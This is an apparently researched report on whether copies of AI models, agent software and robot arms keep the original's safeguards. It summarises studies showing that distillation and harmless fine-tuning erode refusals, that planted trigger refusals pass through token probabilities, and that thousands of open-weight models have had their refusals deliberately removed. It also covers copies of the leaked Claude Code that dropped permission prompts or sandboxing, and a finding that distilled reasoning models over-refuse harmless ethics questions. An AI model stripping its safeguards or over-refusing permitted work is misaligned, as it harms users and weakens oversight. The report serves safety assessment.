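These are the worst cases. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, no student's rate exceeded 6% after distillation, so a buyer who tested only with AdvBench would have missed most of the damage to the Gemma model.

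Chat-format training also produced the most useful students. Inside the models, it had shifted the pattern of activity associated with refusal and made harmful prompts harder to distinguish from harmless ones. Plain-text training left the refusal pattern and the distinction between prompts largely intact.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their figures suggest that it depends on both the student's and the teacher's formats. The Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate rose to 18.3% when only the student used the chat format, to 16.9% when only the teacher did, and to 51.4% when both did. Mismatched formats may make the student learn less from the teacher, including less of whatever weakens its refusals.

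Models trained to reason step by step can lose even more safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched ordinary chat models. On a set of adversarial prompts, the share of safe answers fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the distilled reasoning models. Accuracy on a well-known set of 500 mathematics problems rose from about 50% for the chat models to 71% for the reasoning models.

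This drop in refusals could have either cause. If a distilled model started from the matched chat model, it lost refusals during distillation. If it started from weights that had only been pre-trained, it never had them and didn't learn them from the training data. Anyone repeating the comparison would need to record which weights the developer started from to tell these cases apart.

Kini and colleagues also tested two other ways of making a reasoning model. Training on written-out reasoning raised the average toxicity score of the models' text from 17.7% to 41.9%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good reasoning and uses no text from a teacher model, raised it to 31.4%, so this kind of damage can happen without copying.

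The models trained on written-out reasoning also refused to answer 83% of short, harmless questions about right and wrong, compared with under 1% for the chat models.

### Teaching refusals on purpose

A copier can collect the missing refusals, but their absence may not be the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues tried collecting them in February 2026. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three chat models on its replies. They then tested these models on 3,150 different harmful prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers.

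The teacher gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time, much less often than Meditron. All three students still gave unsafe answers more often after the training than before it.

| Student | Before | After training on all of o1-mini's replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

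The change for Llama was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.73), although Llama gave significantly fewer safe answers because more of its replies were incoherent or irrelevant. Gemma and Qwen consistently got worse across repeated training runs. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA made little difference, with a rate of 19.8%.

Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations. First, they think many of o1-mini's replies were poor training examples. About a third were "boundary" cases, such as a careful discussion of controversial history or a cautious response to a role-play. Those replies were safe, but a student model that learned to discuss dangerous subjects this way might not stop where o1-mini did. The researchers tested this by training only on simple refusals. Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before training, while Gemma still became less safe, but by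 a smaller amount.

This is good evidence that the choice of refusals matters, but it isn't conclusive. Removing the boundary cases also made the training set smaller, and less training might cause less erosion. Training a student on an equally small random sample of all the replies would help separate the two effects.

The researchers also suggest that distillation amplified o1-mini's weaknesses, though the evidence for this is weaker. The teacher's unsafe-answer rate was 3.1%, so some unsafe answers presumably entered the training data, but the researchers didn't trace the students' failures to those answers.

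The explanation they consider most important is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a narrow task erases what a model learned earlier. All three students got worse at school mathematics, with Llama's score falling from 70% to 63%. But Llama's score fell just as much when it trained on simple refusals, and that version became safer, refusing more reliably. Forgetting may therefore have contributed to the loss of safety, but it does not always cause it.

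A student model can also become less safe by becoming more fluent. Before training, Qwen often gave incoherent replies in Swahili, which GPT-4o marked as invalid. After training, it gave fewer invalid replies and more unsafe ones, because some of its earlier safety in Swahili had come from being unable to write the harmful answer.

### Traits hidden in harmless text

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in a 2025 paper. They trained students on sequences of numbers written by a teacher with an unusual trait, and the students acquired the trait even when the data had been filtered. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

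*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* measures whether student models inherit a loss of safety in this way. Uwe König and colleagues weakened two teacher models' refusals by interfering with their internal activity, collected the teachers' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained students from the same model families on those answers. The table gives the rates of unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests.

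| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Slight | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The researchers measure the effect by dividing the student's rise in unsafe answers by the teacher's. With the strongest weakening, Qwen's teacher rose by 88 percentage points (from 4% to 92%) and its student by 54 (from 6% to 60%), a ratio of 0.61. The corresponding ratio for Llama was 0.32. Llama's student barely changed until the teacher was answering nearly every harmful request, and at the strongest setting 19% of the teacher's replies to those requests were garbled. The Qwen figures are easier to interpret because its teacher never produced garbled text.

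Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the problem, because every prompt was harmless. Anyone distilling from a model of unknown origin should therefore also test the teacher's safety, especially if the teacher and student derive from the same model.

Training on another model's harmless answers doesn't always seriously erode safety. The two students of intact teachers trained only on harmless answers, and their unsafe-answer rates were only one or two points above their teachers', far less damage than in the medical experiment. These students came from the same families as their teachers, so the answers were probably close to what they would have written anyway and required only small changes to their weights. They also saw far fewer examples.

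Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found in October that hidden transfer works for some traits and not others. They gave teacher models two hidden properties: knowledge of the questions in a science or reasoning test, and a planted refusal that made the teacher decline any request containing certain trigger words. They then trained student models on the teachers' output for unrelated tasks.

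Training on the teachers' written answers to general questions passed the test knowledge to the students, raising their average score on a graduate-level science test from 26% to 31%. The planted refusals didn't pass through text. With the most effective trigger, the teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests, while students trained on their text refused at most 3%.

The result changed when students were trained on the teacher's token probabilities. On the general questions, one Gemma student refused 85.5% of triggered requests, although its training data contained no example of the planted refusal. Token probabilities contain information about answers the teacher didn't give. If a teacher's chance of starting with "I'm sorry" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the change will probably never appear in a collection of its answers, but it will appear in the probabilities.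 The effect varied a lot between students, and the smallest, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, refused only 19%.

These results fit König's. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a broad trait alters nearly all of a teacher's output, whereas a conditional one alters it only when the condition occurs. König's team interfered with the teachers while they wrote every answer, so even the harmless answers may have carried traces of the change. An intact model's refusals are conditional on a harmful request, so on this account a student trained only on harmless answers shouldn't be expected to learn to refuse.

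That is an inference from an artificial case, since a refusal that depends on trigger words is much narrower than a chatbot's ordinary refusal to help with weapons. Mansurov and colleagues also ran most of their experiments only once. Training on token probabilities isn't always good for safety either. Zhang and colleagues cite another study in which it made student models lose more of their safety than training on text did.

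### Methods that made students safer

*SafeSteer*, a 2026 method by Hao Li and colleagues, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that distillation removes safety. The teacher is the same model as the student, but with its internal activity adjusted so that it refuses almost everything. The student generates replies to 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

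Li and colleagues restrict the training to 50 tokens closely associated with refusing. This limits side effects on the model's other behavior, while the harmful prompts supply the missing refusals, so the method addresses both causes of loss.

| Student | Average unsafe-answer rate before | After SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% |
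| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% |

The rates are averages over seven safety tests. General ability hardly changed. The average score for Qwen2.5-7B went from 68.9 to 69.2. The gain for Llama-3-8B was tiny, and an existing method that learns from examples of preferred answers did better on that model, at 2.5%.

SafeSteer wouldn't help a company reproduce Claude's refusals by copying Claude through a chat window. It requires access to the teacher's internal activity and token probabilities, and its teacher is an altered version of the student. It transfers a stronger form of a behaviour the student already has. The company could still use SafeSteer after the copying to repair its own model.

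Zhang's training on simple refusals is less impressive as a method but more relevant to copying, because it used only text from a commercial model and cut Llama's unsafe-answer rate by more than half. The researchers had to send the commercial model thousands of harmful prompts and remove the ambiguous replies, so a copier has to want the safeguard and do extra work to get it. The copier also has to test the result, since the same data made Gemma worse.

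Anthropic's statement that safeguards "do not transfer" to distilled models is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it may well be right about copiers who collect mostly coding and reasoning answers. Elsewhere in its brief, the Frontier Model Forum more carefully warns that copiers can replicate a model's abilities "without necessarily replicating" its safety measures.

### Which cyber skills a student learns

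On 20 November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study of what student models learn about cybersecurity. The study concerns skills rather than refusals, but a model's skills determine how much harm could result if it fails to refuse.

According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One version saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning.

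After the initial training, the student given the exact reasoning usually did better than the student given only summaries. Both then went through further training, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning. After that, the student given the exact reasoning did better only when the models could use the largest amount of computing power OpenAI tested; with less, the student given only summaries did better.

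OpenAI takes the results as a sign that hiding its models' reasoning can limit the spread of skills useful in cyberattacks. That seems fair for attackers who can afford a lot of computing power. For attackers who can't, the results suggest that hiding the reasoning offers less protection, because a student model learned enough from the visible output to match or beat its rival. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep the reasoning hidden. Neither news account gives the scores.

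The tasks in the study were defensive, so the teacher model was unlikely to refuse them. But finding a weakness in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix the weakness or exploit it.

### From small models to frontier ones

Experiments on small models give fairly strong evidence that training on another model's useful answers doesn't reliably pass on its refusals, and often weakens those the student model already had. The size of the loss varies greatly with the student, the data and the format, so no single figure from these studies predicts how much another model will lose.

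Frontier models are much larger than the students in these experiments, most of which had between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues tried some bigger students, and in two of the families, unsafe answers rose less in the bigger model. The rise was 2.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B, and 16.6 points for Gemma-2-2B and 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B, although the two Gemma models belong to different generations. Larger models might lose less of their safety behavior, but two pairs of models are too few to extrapolate to systems many times their size.

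The amount of copied data also differs. Jahan and Sun used 25,000 answers, whereas the campaigns that Toner described to the Senate involved over 16 million exchanges. More data made the medical student model less safe, but millions of exchanges could include thousands of refusals, and a company building a flagship model would mix the copied answers with a lot of other material.

The most important difference may be that the experiments generally test the student as soon as distillation is finished, while a company can give the model its own safety training before release. That training might restore the lost refusals or add new ones, in which case the finished model's safety would depend more on the company's work than on the model it copied. A company that skipped this step would release a model closer to the students in the experiments.

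A frontier developer could settle part of this question with fairly little work. OpenAI has already trained student models on a stronger model's output and measured their cyber skills. It could give the same models a set of harmful requests before and after that training and publish how many they refuse.

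## Copied weights and copied source code

Copying a model's weights or a product's source code often preserves more of the original's safety features than distillation does, but copiers can later lose them by changing the copy or failing to maintain it.

### An exact copy on its first day

An exact copy of the weights starts with all of the original's learned safeguards, including any gaps in them, but without the operator's filters, monitors and account checks. The operator may later fix a flaw in the original that remains in the copy, so an assessor should compare the copy with both the version the copier took and the current version. The first comparison shows what the copier changed, and the second also shows which fixes the copy lacks.

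### Why refusals are easy to lose

Many people who copy a model then *fine-tune* it, or train it further for a particular job. A hospital might train a downloaded chat model on its own paperwork. As with distillation, fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this can happen. They took two chat models that refused most harmful requests and trained them on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions. They either adjusted all the weights or used LoRA, the method from the medical experiment, which takes less compute. The table shows the unsafe-answer rates.

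| Model | What they trained | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

When the researchers trained all the weights, 100 examples were enough to remove most of the refusals. They used each example five times, in batches of 20, so the training took only 25 adjustments to the weights.

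Some of these models got so much worse at other tasks that a developer would probably notice. Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 69% to 55% after full training on 100 examples, and to 28% after 5,000. The test has four options per question, so 28% is barely better than guessing, and few people would release that model. A developer would be more likely to release the Llama model trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples, which lost only about three points on the knowledge test, but its unsafe-answer rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. Qwen's rate hardly changed after the same training, so developers can't assume a method that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

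Giving the models more safety training beforehand didn't prevent the damage. Guo and colleagues made versions of both models that gave no unsafe answers on the same test, then trained all their weights on 100 harmless examples. Their unsafe-answer rates rose to between 60% and 86%. A perfect score on a refusal test is therefore weak evidence that the refusals will survive further training.

These results fit the view that safety training is a fragile "wrapper" around a model's abilities. The model learns to decline certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them remains in the weights.

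The best evidence for this account is that the researchers repaired the damage easily. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe-answer rate back to 0% in models that had trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples did the same for models that had trained on 5,000 harmless ones. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model which requests are dangerous, so the damaged models could almost certainly still recognise them.

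Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly a damaged model favoured, at each layer, words that begin a refusal and words that begin a helpful answer. The signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for helping grew more.

The researchers then copied the final layer's activity from the intact model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the intact model's preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the final layer caused the change. But a model computes its next word almost directly from the final layer's activity, so copying that activity would restore most of the preference for refusing wherever the damage was.

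*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises other research that fits this account. Some researchers found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small fraction of the weights. Others attribute the fragility to the amount of pre-training data, which makes a model revert quickly towards its earlier behaviour when it is trained further.

The choice of harmless data also affects how much safety a model loses. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that unsafe answers increased after researchers trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on school mathematics, on judging the sentiment of sentences, or on code. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken safety the most. Someone who trains a model only to make it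 a better mathematics tutor could therefore weaken its refusals by accident.

Choosing the data carefully may prevent this. *DataShield* (2026) scored harmless examples by how much they were likely to weaken a model's safety. Models trained on the 1,000 examples with the lowest scores were safer than they had been before training. Guo and colleagues had less success with two other methods. Each selected the 100 examples that should have conflicted least with Llama's safety training, but the model's unsafe-answer rate still rose to 53% with one method and 67% with the other, compared with 76% for random examples.

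Image generators have the same problem. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmful output could return after harmless fine-tuning, even when image quality stayed the same or improved.

### Compressed and merged models

People who copy a model also change its weights without further training. *Compression* stores each weight less precisely, for example as 0.18 instead of 0.1837, so the model fits on a laptop. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.

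Compressing or merging a model could affect its refusals, but the fine-tuning results can't predict by how much. Compression makes small changes throughout the model without targeting any particular behaviour. Merging a model that refuses harmful requests with one that never refuses could plausibly produce something in between. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counted 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges of models whose refusals had already been removed. It didn't measure how compression or merging affects a model with intact refusals.

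A buyer should therefore test the exact file that will run. A compressed copy usually has the original's name plus a short suffix, and a seller may quote the original's safety scores even though the copy's weights are different.

### Models altered on purpose

People also deliberately alter open-weight models so that they stop refusing requests, and several counts suggest that this is common. The Financial Times investigated these altered models in May 2026, and The Irish Times reported its findings in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

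The newspaper and Alice, an AI safety group, tested some altered versions of Meta and Google models. The altered versions answered questions about biological weapons and malware, including some on topics that one of the originals had refused to discuss. The dangerous knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

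The toolmaker has a reason to advertise a large number, and the independent figures are lower. Across all methods, 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Judging by its monthly figures, roughly 800 of them were made with the toolmaker's software. The toolmaker's total covers two more months and may include compressed copies, which could explain much of the difference.

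An earlier academic census, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 2%. The number of new altered models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Altered models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few popular models raise that average considerably, since even the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because one person or automated system can download the same file repeatedly.

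These counts can't be added together, because they cover overlapping periods and come from different methods. 10a Labs searched for telltale words in model names and descriptions and had GPT-5 classify the results, so it probably missed some models and wrongly included others. Both surveys found thousands of altered models, so anyone who downloads an unofficial version of a well-known model should check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

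Deleting an altered model from Hugging Face doesn't remove it from circulation. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each altered model, often under other people's accounts or on other sites. But three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, so a site could remove many of them by acting against a few accounts.

10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended altered models. It classified 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The others could have had legitimate or harmful uses, but their developers had still chosen a model without its usual refusals.

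### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic released a version that accidentally included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the source code. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak exposed about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed that some internal source code had leaked and attributed this to "a release packaging issue caused by human error".

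Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Inside Claude Code*. NDTV's *2026 Just Got Crazy* (2026) notes that the leak didn't include the model's weights. Anyone running the leaked code therefore has to connect it to a model. If they connect it to Claude through Anthropic's service, Claude's refusals and any filters on Anthropic's servers still apply, but if they choose another company's model, they get that model's refusals instead.

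The permission prompts are different because they are part of the code, so a faithful copy of the code would include them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules, whatever the model tries to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code prompts the user by default to approve every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

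Claude Code can also run commands in a *sandbox*, which limits what they can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two limits, one on which directories the agent can use and another on which servers it can contact. Both are necessary because an agent taken over by a malicious web page could use unrestricted network access to send private files to a stranger, or unrestricted file access to break out of the sandbox.

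Claude Code's sandbox is easy to overestimate, even in the original. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, lists it as optional. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that the operating system enforces the sandbox on the shell commands it covers, but some of the agent's other tools run outside the sandbox. The handbook also mentions reviews by a classifier that runs on the server, so a copy of the code wouldn't include the classifier.

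Anthropic has since changed the default. In auto mode, Claude decides whether an action needs the user's approval, and separate safeguards check actions before they run. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic also says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If that is right, a copy that preserves the prompts from March protects its users less well than the current product. However, Anthropic was testing its own feature, and auto mode also makes the product more convenient.

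### Whether copies and rewrites kept the safeguards

Nobody appears to have published a test comparing Claude Code's permission prompts and sandbox with those of its copies and rewrites. The developers' own records provide some evidence, but they describe particular versions, and the software may have changed since.

Some copiers intentionally removed safeguards. The publishers of one copy state in its introduction that they removed security instructions the original adds to the model's prompts.

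Another group rewrote Claude Code's design in a different programming language and tried to reproduce many of its checks. On 3 April 2026, *claw-code/rust* (2026) listed all nine of the original's checks on shell commands as complete, including the one that decides when to use a sandbox. But *ROADMAP #87*, an entry in the project's public list of known problems, records that a new workspace gives the agent full access by default and that the program's health check doesn't mention this. A user who accepted the default settings would therefore have had less protection than the original's prompts provided.

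This case also shows how reading the code could mislead an assessor. The code still contains the permission system, so an assessor using a checklist of features would mark it as kept. To find out whether the program requests permission, the assessor would have to install it, keep the default settings and ask it to change a file.

The closest published test concerns another agent, OpenClaw, whose open-source code several Chinese companies have used to build products. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, gave OpenClaw and five related products 205 security tests. When OpenClaw and Moonshot's KimiClaw both used the same Kimi model, KimiClaw carried out 67% of the unsafe tasks in one category and 57% in another, compared with 8% and 14% for OpenClaw.

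The difference probably came from the software around the model. KimiClaw did poorly even though it had an additional safeguard that blocked messages containing certain sensitive terms. However, the number of tests was small. The reported percentages would fit 12 tests with 8 failures against 1, and 7 tests with 4 failures against 1. The experiment shows that a product built on another agent can be much less safe in some respects, but it doesn't show how the rewrites of Claude Code would perform.

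Someone who copies parts of one agent into another can also lose a safeguard if the second agent has no equivalent. *Harness Engineering* found that OpenAI's Codex had a substantial built-in sandbox, while OpenCode relied on permission rules and had no sandbox. An agent called Hermes had about 642,000 lines of code but relied on whichever external system ran its commands to isolate them. Even a large, capable program may therefore depend on its user to supply this protection.

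### Missed security fixes

Copied software, like copied weights, can miss security fixes made to the original. *A Slicing-Based Approach for Detecting and Patching Vulnerable Code Clones* (2025) notes that developers can overlook duplicates even within a single program. It cites a 1995 study that found 12% of the 714,479 lines in the X Window System, a widely used graphics program, were duplicates.

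The problem is larger when the copy belongs to someone else. A *fork* is a copy of a project's code that can develop separately from the original. PANDA, a tool for analysing software, began as a fork of the computer emulator QEMU and rarely imported QEMU's later changes. When QEMU's developers fixed a serious flaw that PANDA had inherited, the fix didn't reach PANDA.

Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, searched for other cases like this. They started with 7,162 projects that had known flaws and traced each flaw into other copies of the code. They found 2.2 million forks that had contained at least one of the flaws. In 77.7% of those forks, the latest version still seemed to lack a fix.

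That figure exaggerates the practical danger, since many forks are personal copies that nobody else uses. Only 1,364 of the apparently unfixed forks met the researchers' standard for popularity. The automated search also couldn't recognise every fix, because some developers repair the flaw in their own way.

Lefeuvre and colleagues therefore checked a smaller sample by hand. They chose serious flaws in popular, recently active forks and excluded cases where the affected files no longer existed. This left 195 pairs of a fork and a flaw, across 41 forks. The fix was missing in 135 pairs (69%). In the other 60, the fork's developers had applied an equivalent fix. Two forks accounted for more than half the sample, but without them the fix was still missing in 60% of pairs.

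When the automated search flagged a serious flaw in a popular fork, it was right 69% of the time. That figure is not the share of all copies that miss fixes. The researchers checked only whether the fix was present, not whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The researchers contacted the developers of the affected forks, except for a few marked as deprecated or unsuitable for use. Of the 13 responses, 9 confirmed the flaw. The developers of Sony's version of the Linux kernel for Xperia phones fixed theirs within days. Most of the others who replied acknowledged the problem but didn't have enough people to keep up with the original project.

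Developers may not add a fix to copied code even when someone offers them one. *VulCoCo* (2025), which presents a method for finding duplicated flaws, reports submitting 400 fixes to 284 projects. Developers had accepted 75 of the fixes (19%) when the paper came out. Some of the rest may still have been waiting for review, and some developers may have disagreed that their software was at risk.

People who copied Claude Code's leaked source have a harder time fixing flaws than people who fork an open-source project. When developers fix a flaw in an open-source project, anyone can read the change and apply it to their own copy. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's full source, so the copiers would have to find most flaws and write the fixes themselves. The exception is the sandbox component, which Anthropic released as open source, so copiers who use it can install the same updates as everyone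 else.

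## Copied robots, drones and vehicles

A company that copies a robot it has bought sees only the finished parts, so it has to work out which of them prevent injuries and how well each one needs to perform. Someone who copies software can at least read the code that contains a safeguard.

### How a robot arm is made safe

The emergency stop is the most familiar protection on an industrial arm. According to *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, by the Danish company Universal Robots, its arms make a "Stop Category 0" if someone cuts a wire in the emergency-stop circuit or if the arm exceeds a safety limit. The controller then immediately removes power from the motors. A broken wire therefore stops the robot instead of leaving it running with an emergency-stop button that doesn't work.

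The controller also enforces limits, such as how far and how fast each joint may turn. Arms that share a workspace with people need limits on force as well. The company that installs the robot chooses the settings after a risk assessment of how the robot could hurt someone at that site. Universal Robots warns that its safety system doesn't monitor the tool on the end of the arm, so the same arm might be harmless with a foam gripper but dangerous with a blade.

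These limits are only as reliable as the electronics that enforce them. A safety controller therefore usually has two channels that check each other, and either can stop the arm. Engineers grade this reliability by *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Level b means 3 to 10 dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and level d means at most one.

In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, the required level depends on the robot's class. According to IBF Solutions, Class I robots, which are very weak, usually need only level b, while Class II covers the vast majority of robots and has stricter requirements. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists other changes, including a method for measuring the maximum force of a Class I robot and cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. The new edition also includes the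 formerly separate rules for robots that work beside people.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) applies to finished installations, from design and commissioning through maintenance to disposal. A manufacturer can also pay an independent test body to certify its robot, but the certificate covers only that manufacturer's model, so a copy needs a separate certificate.

### What a rival can measure

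A competitor that buys a robot arm and measures it with good instruments can learn a lot about how it behaves, but much less about why its designers trusted it.

| Safety feature | What a rival can see or measure | What a rival can't |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The button, the wiring and the stopping distance | Which faults the designers tested |
| Speed and force limits | Top speed and contact force | The margin allowed for ageing sensors |
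| Safety controller | The number of processors and circuits | The failure analysis and the expected failure rate |
| Brakes | Shape, size and holding force when new | Manufacturing tolerances and wear-test records |
| Risk assessment | Nothing | The hazards at each site and the reasons for the settings |
| Certification | The certificate | The test records behind it |

A *failure analysis* is the engineers' list of how each part could fail and what the robot would do next. Testing can't easily replace it. If a rival ran ten arms day and night for a year, it would collect 87,600 hours of operation but, at the worst failure rate level d allows, have only about an 8% chance of seeing a dangerous failure.

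Some protections operate only after something else has failed. Universal Robots' *Safe Brake System* describes how the company's UR Series arms check their brakes before cutting power to the motors. If the brakes haven't engaged, the arm keeps its motors on and holds still until an operator shuts it down in a controlled way. Without the check, an arm with a failed brake could drop its load. A rival who studied an arm with working brakes might copy the brakes perfectly and never learn about the check.

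### A copy that stops more slowly

Suppose a rival copies a collaborative robot arm, matching its 950 mm reach and 5 kg payload. Both arms react to a stop signal in 0.1 seconds, but the original then takes another 0.2 seconds to brake, while the copy takes 0.5. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If the arm slows at a steady rate, it travels this far before standstill:

Distance = speed × reaction time + ½ × speed × braking time

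At 1 metre per second, the original travels 10 + 10 = 20 cm after the stop signal arrives, and the copy travels 10 + 25 = 35 cm. If a worker's hand is 25 cm from the tool when the signal arrives, the original stops 5 cm short of the hand, but the copy hits it at about 0.63 metres per second.

The gap matters more if a scanner stops the arm when someone approaches, because the person is moving too. Safety engineers often assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, at which a person covers another 48 cm during the copy's extra 0.3 seconds. With the arm's 15 cm added, the scanner should detect people 63 cm further away. A factory that replaced the original arm with the copy and kept the old layout would have too small a safety zone.

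A buyer can find this defect with a high-speed camera, but only under demanding test conditions. At half the speed, with the same braking force, the difference shrinks from 15 cm to less than 4 cm. Heavier loads and an extended arm usually lengthen the stop, so a gentle demonstration with an empty gripper could hide most of the problem.

### Disputes between robot makers

In August 2026 Teradyne Robotics, the parent of Universal Robots, sued the German subsidiary of JAKA, a Chinese maker of collaborative robot arms. Crowe (2026) reports in *Teradyne Robotics ramps up fight against cobot copycats* that Universal Robots had noticed that the two companies' arms looked alike, so it bought a JAKA arm and examined it. Teradyne says the examination pointed to patent infringement.

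According to Le Fil Robotique's *Teradyne Robotics poursuit JAKA pour violation de trois brevets d'Universal Robots* (2026), a machine-written news summary, one of the three patents covers a joint with a safety brake. The European Patent Office's *JOINT FOR A ROBOT* (2016) describes the mechanism. An electromagnet pushes a ratchet into a ring on the motor's axle, and the ring can slip against friction, which presumably lets the joint slow down instead of stopping with a jolt.

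If Teradyne proved that JAKA copied this brake, it would also show that the copy kept the safety feature, at least in outline. A patent ruling wouldn't settle whether the copy had the right friction between ring and axle, which affects how quickly the joint stops.

David Brandt, Universal Robots' technology chief, told Crowe he worried that people could get hurt if copycat arms "are not as safe as they should be", but he didn't cite a test of JAKA's arms. JAKA denies copying. In a statement published with Crowe's *JAKA hits Teradyne Robotics back over patent dispute* (2026), the company says that it develops its own technology, holds more than 300 patents, and commissioned two outside reviews that found no relevant infringement. It calls the doubts about its products' safety unsubstantiated and argues that a collaborative robot's safety depends on the complete application. That is a fair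 description of how the ISO standard works, but a buyer would still want to know how quickly the arm stops.

Teradyne has had more success against another Chinese company, Elite Robots, whose German subsidiary it accuses of copying Universal Robots' software. In April a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction barring the subsidiary from selling the disputed software in Germany (Teradyne Robotics, 2026). Copied control software could include speed and position limits that still work, but Teradyne's announcement includes no comparison of the two companies' safety functions.

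Boston Dynamics' dispute with Ghost Robotics also produced no public evidence about safety. Boston Dynamics sued in November 2022, alleging that two of Ghost's four-legged robots infringed as many as seven patents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Dynamics, Ghost Robotics Settle Cases on Robotic-Dog Tech* (2025). Ghost called the lawsuit "obstructive and baseless". The companies settled in January 2025 on confidential terms. The law firm Goodmans notes that Boston Dynamics had signed an open letter condemning the weaponisation of general-purpose robots. A pledge like that is an operating safeguard, and it wouldn't bind another company that copied the robot's design.

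Two recent disputes over humanoid robots provide even less evidence about whether safety features are copied. Tesla accused Proception, a startup founded by a former engineer on its Optimus robot, of taking trade secrets, and the two settled in June 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Ex-Tesla Optimus engineer settles trade secret lawsuit and raises $11M*). Proception makes robot hands, for which grip force is a safety concern, but the reported settlement doesn't establish that it copied a hand, let alone a force limit. In September the Chinese startup JoyIn accused OpenAI of copying the model and website of its Aether humanoid. JoyIn's founder pointed to technical and visual similarities and announced legal action (Loupia, 2026, *Une start-up chinoise accuse OpenAI d'avoir copié son modèle pour robots humanoïdes*). Such similarities wouldn't show whether any safety feature had been copied.

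Original designs can have safety problems too. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleges in a lawsuit that the company "gutted" his safety plan after investors had seen it. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. The case doesn't involve allegations of copying, but if Gruendel is right, a faithful copy of Figure's robot would also reproduce the effects of gutting the plan.

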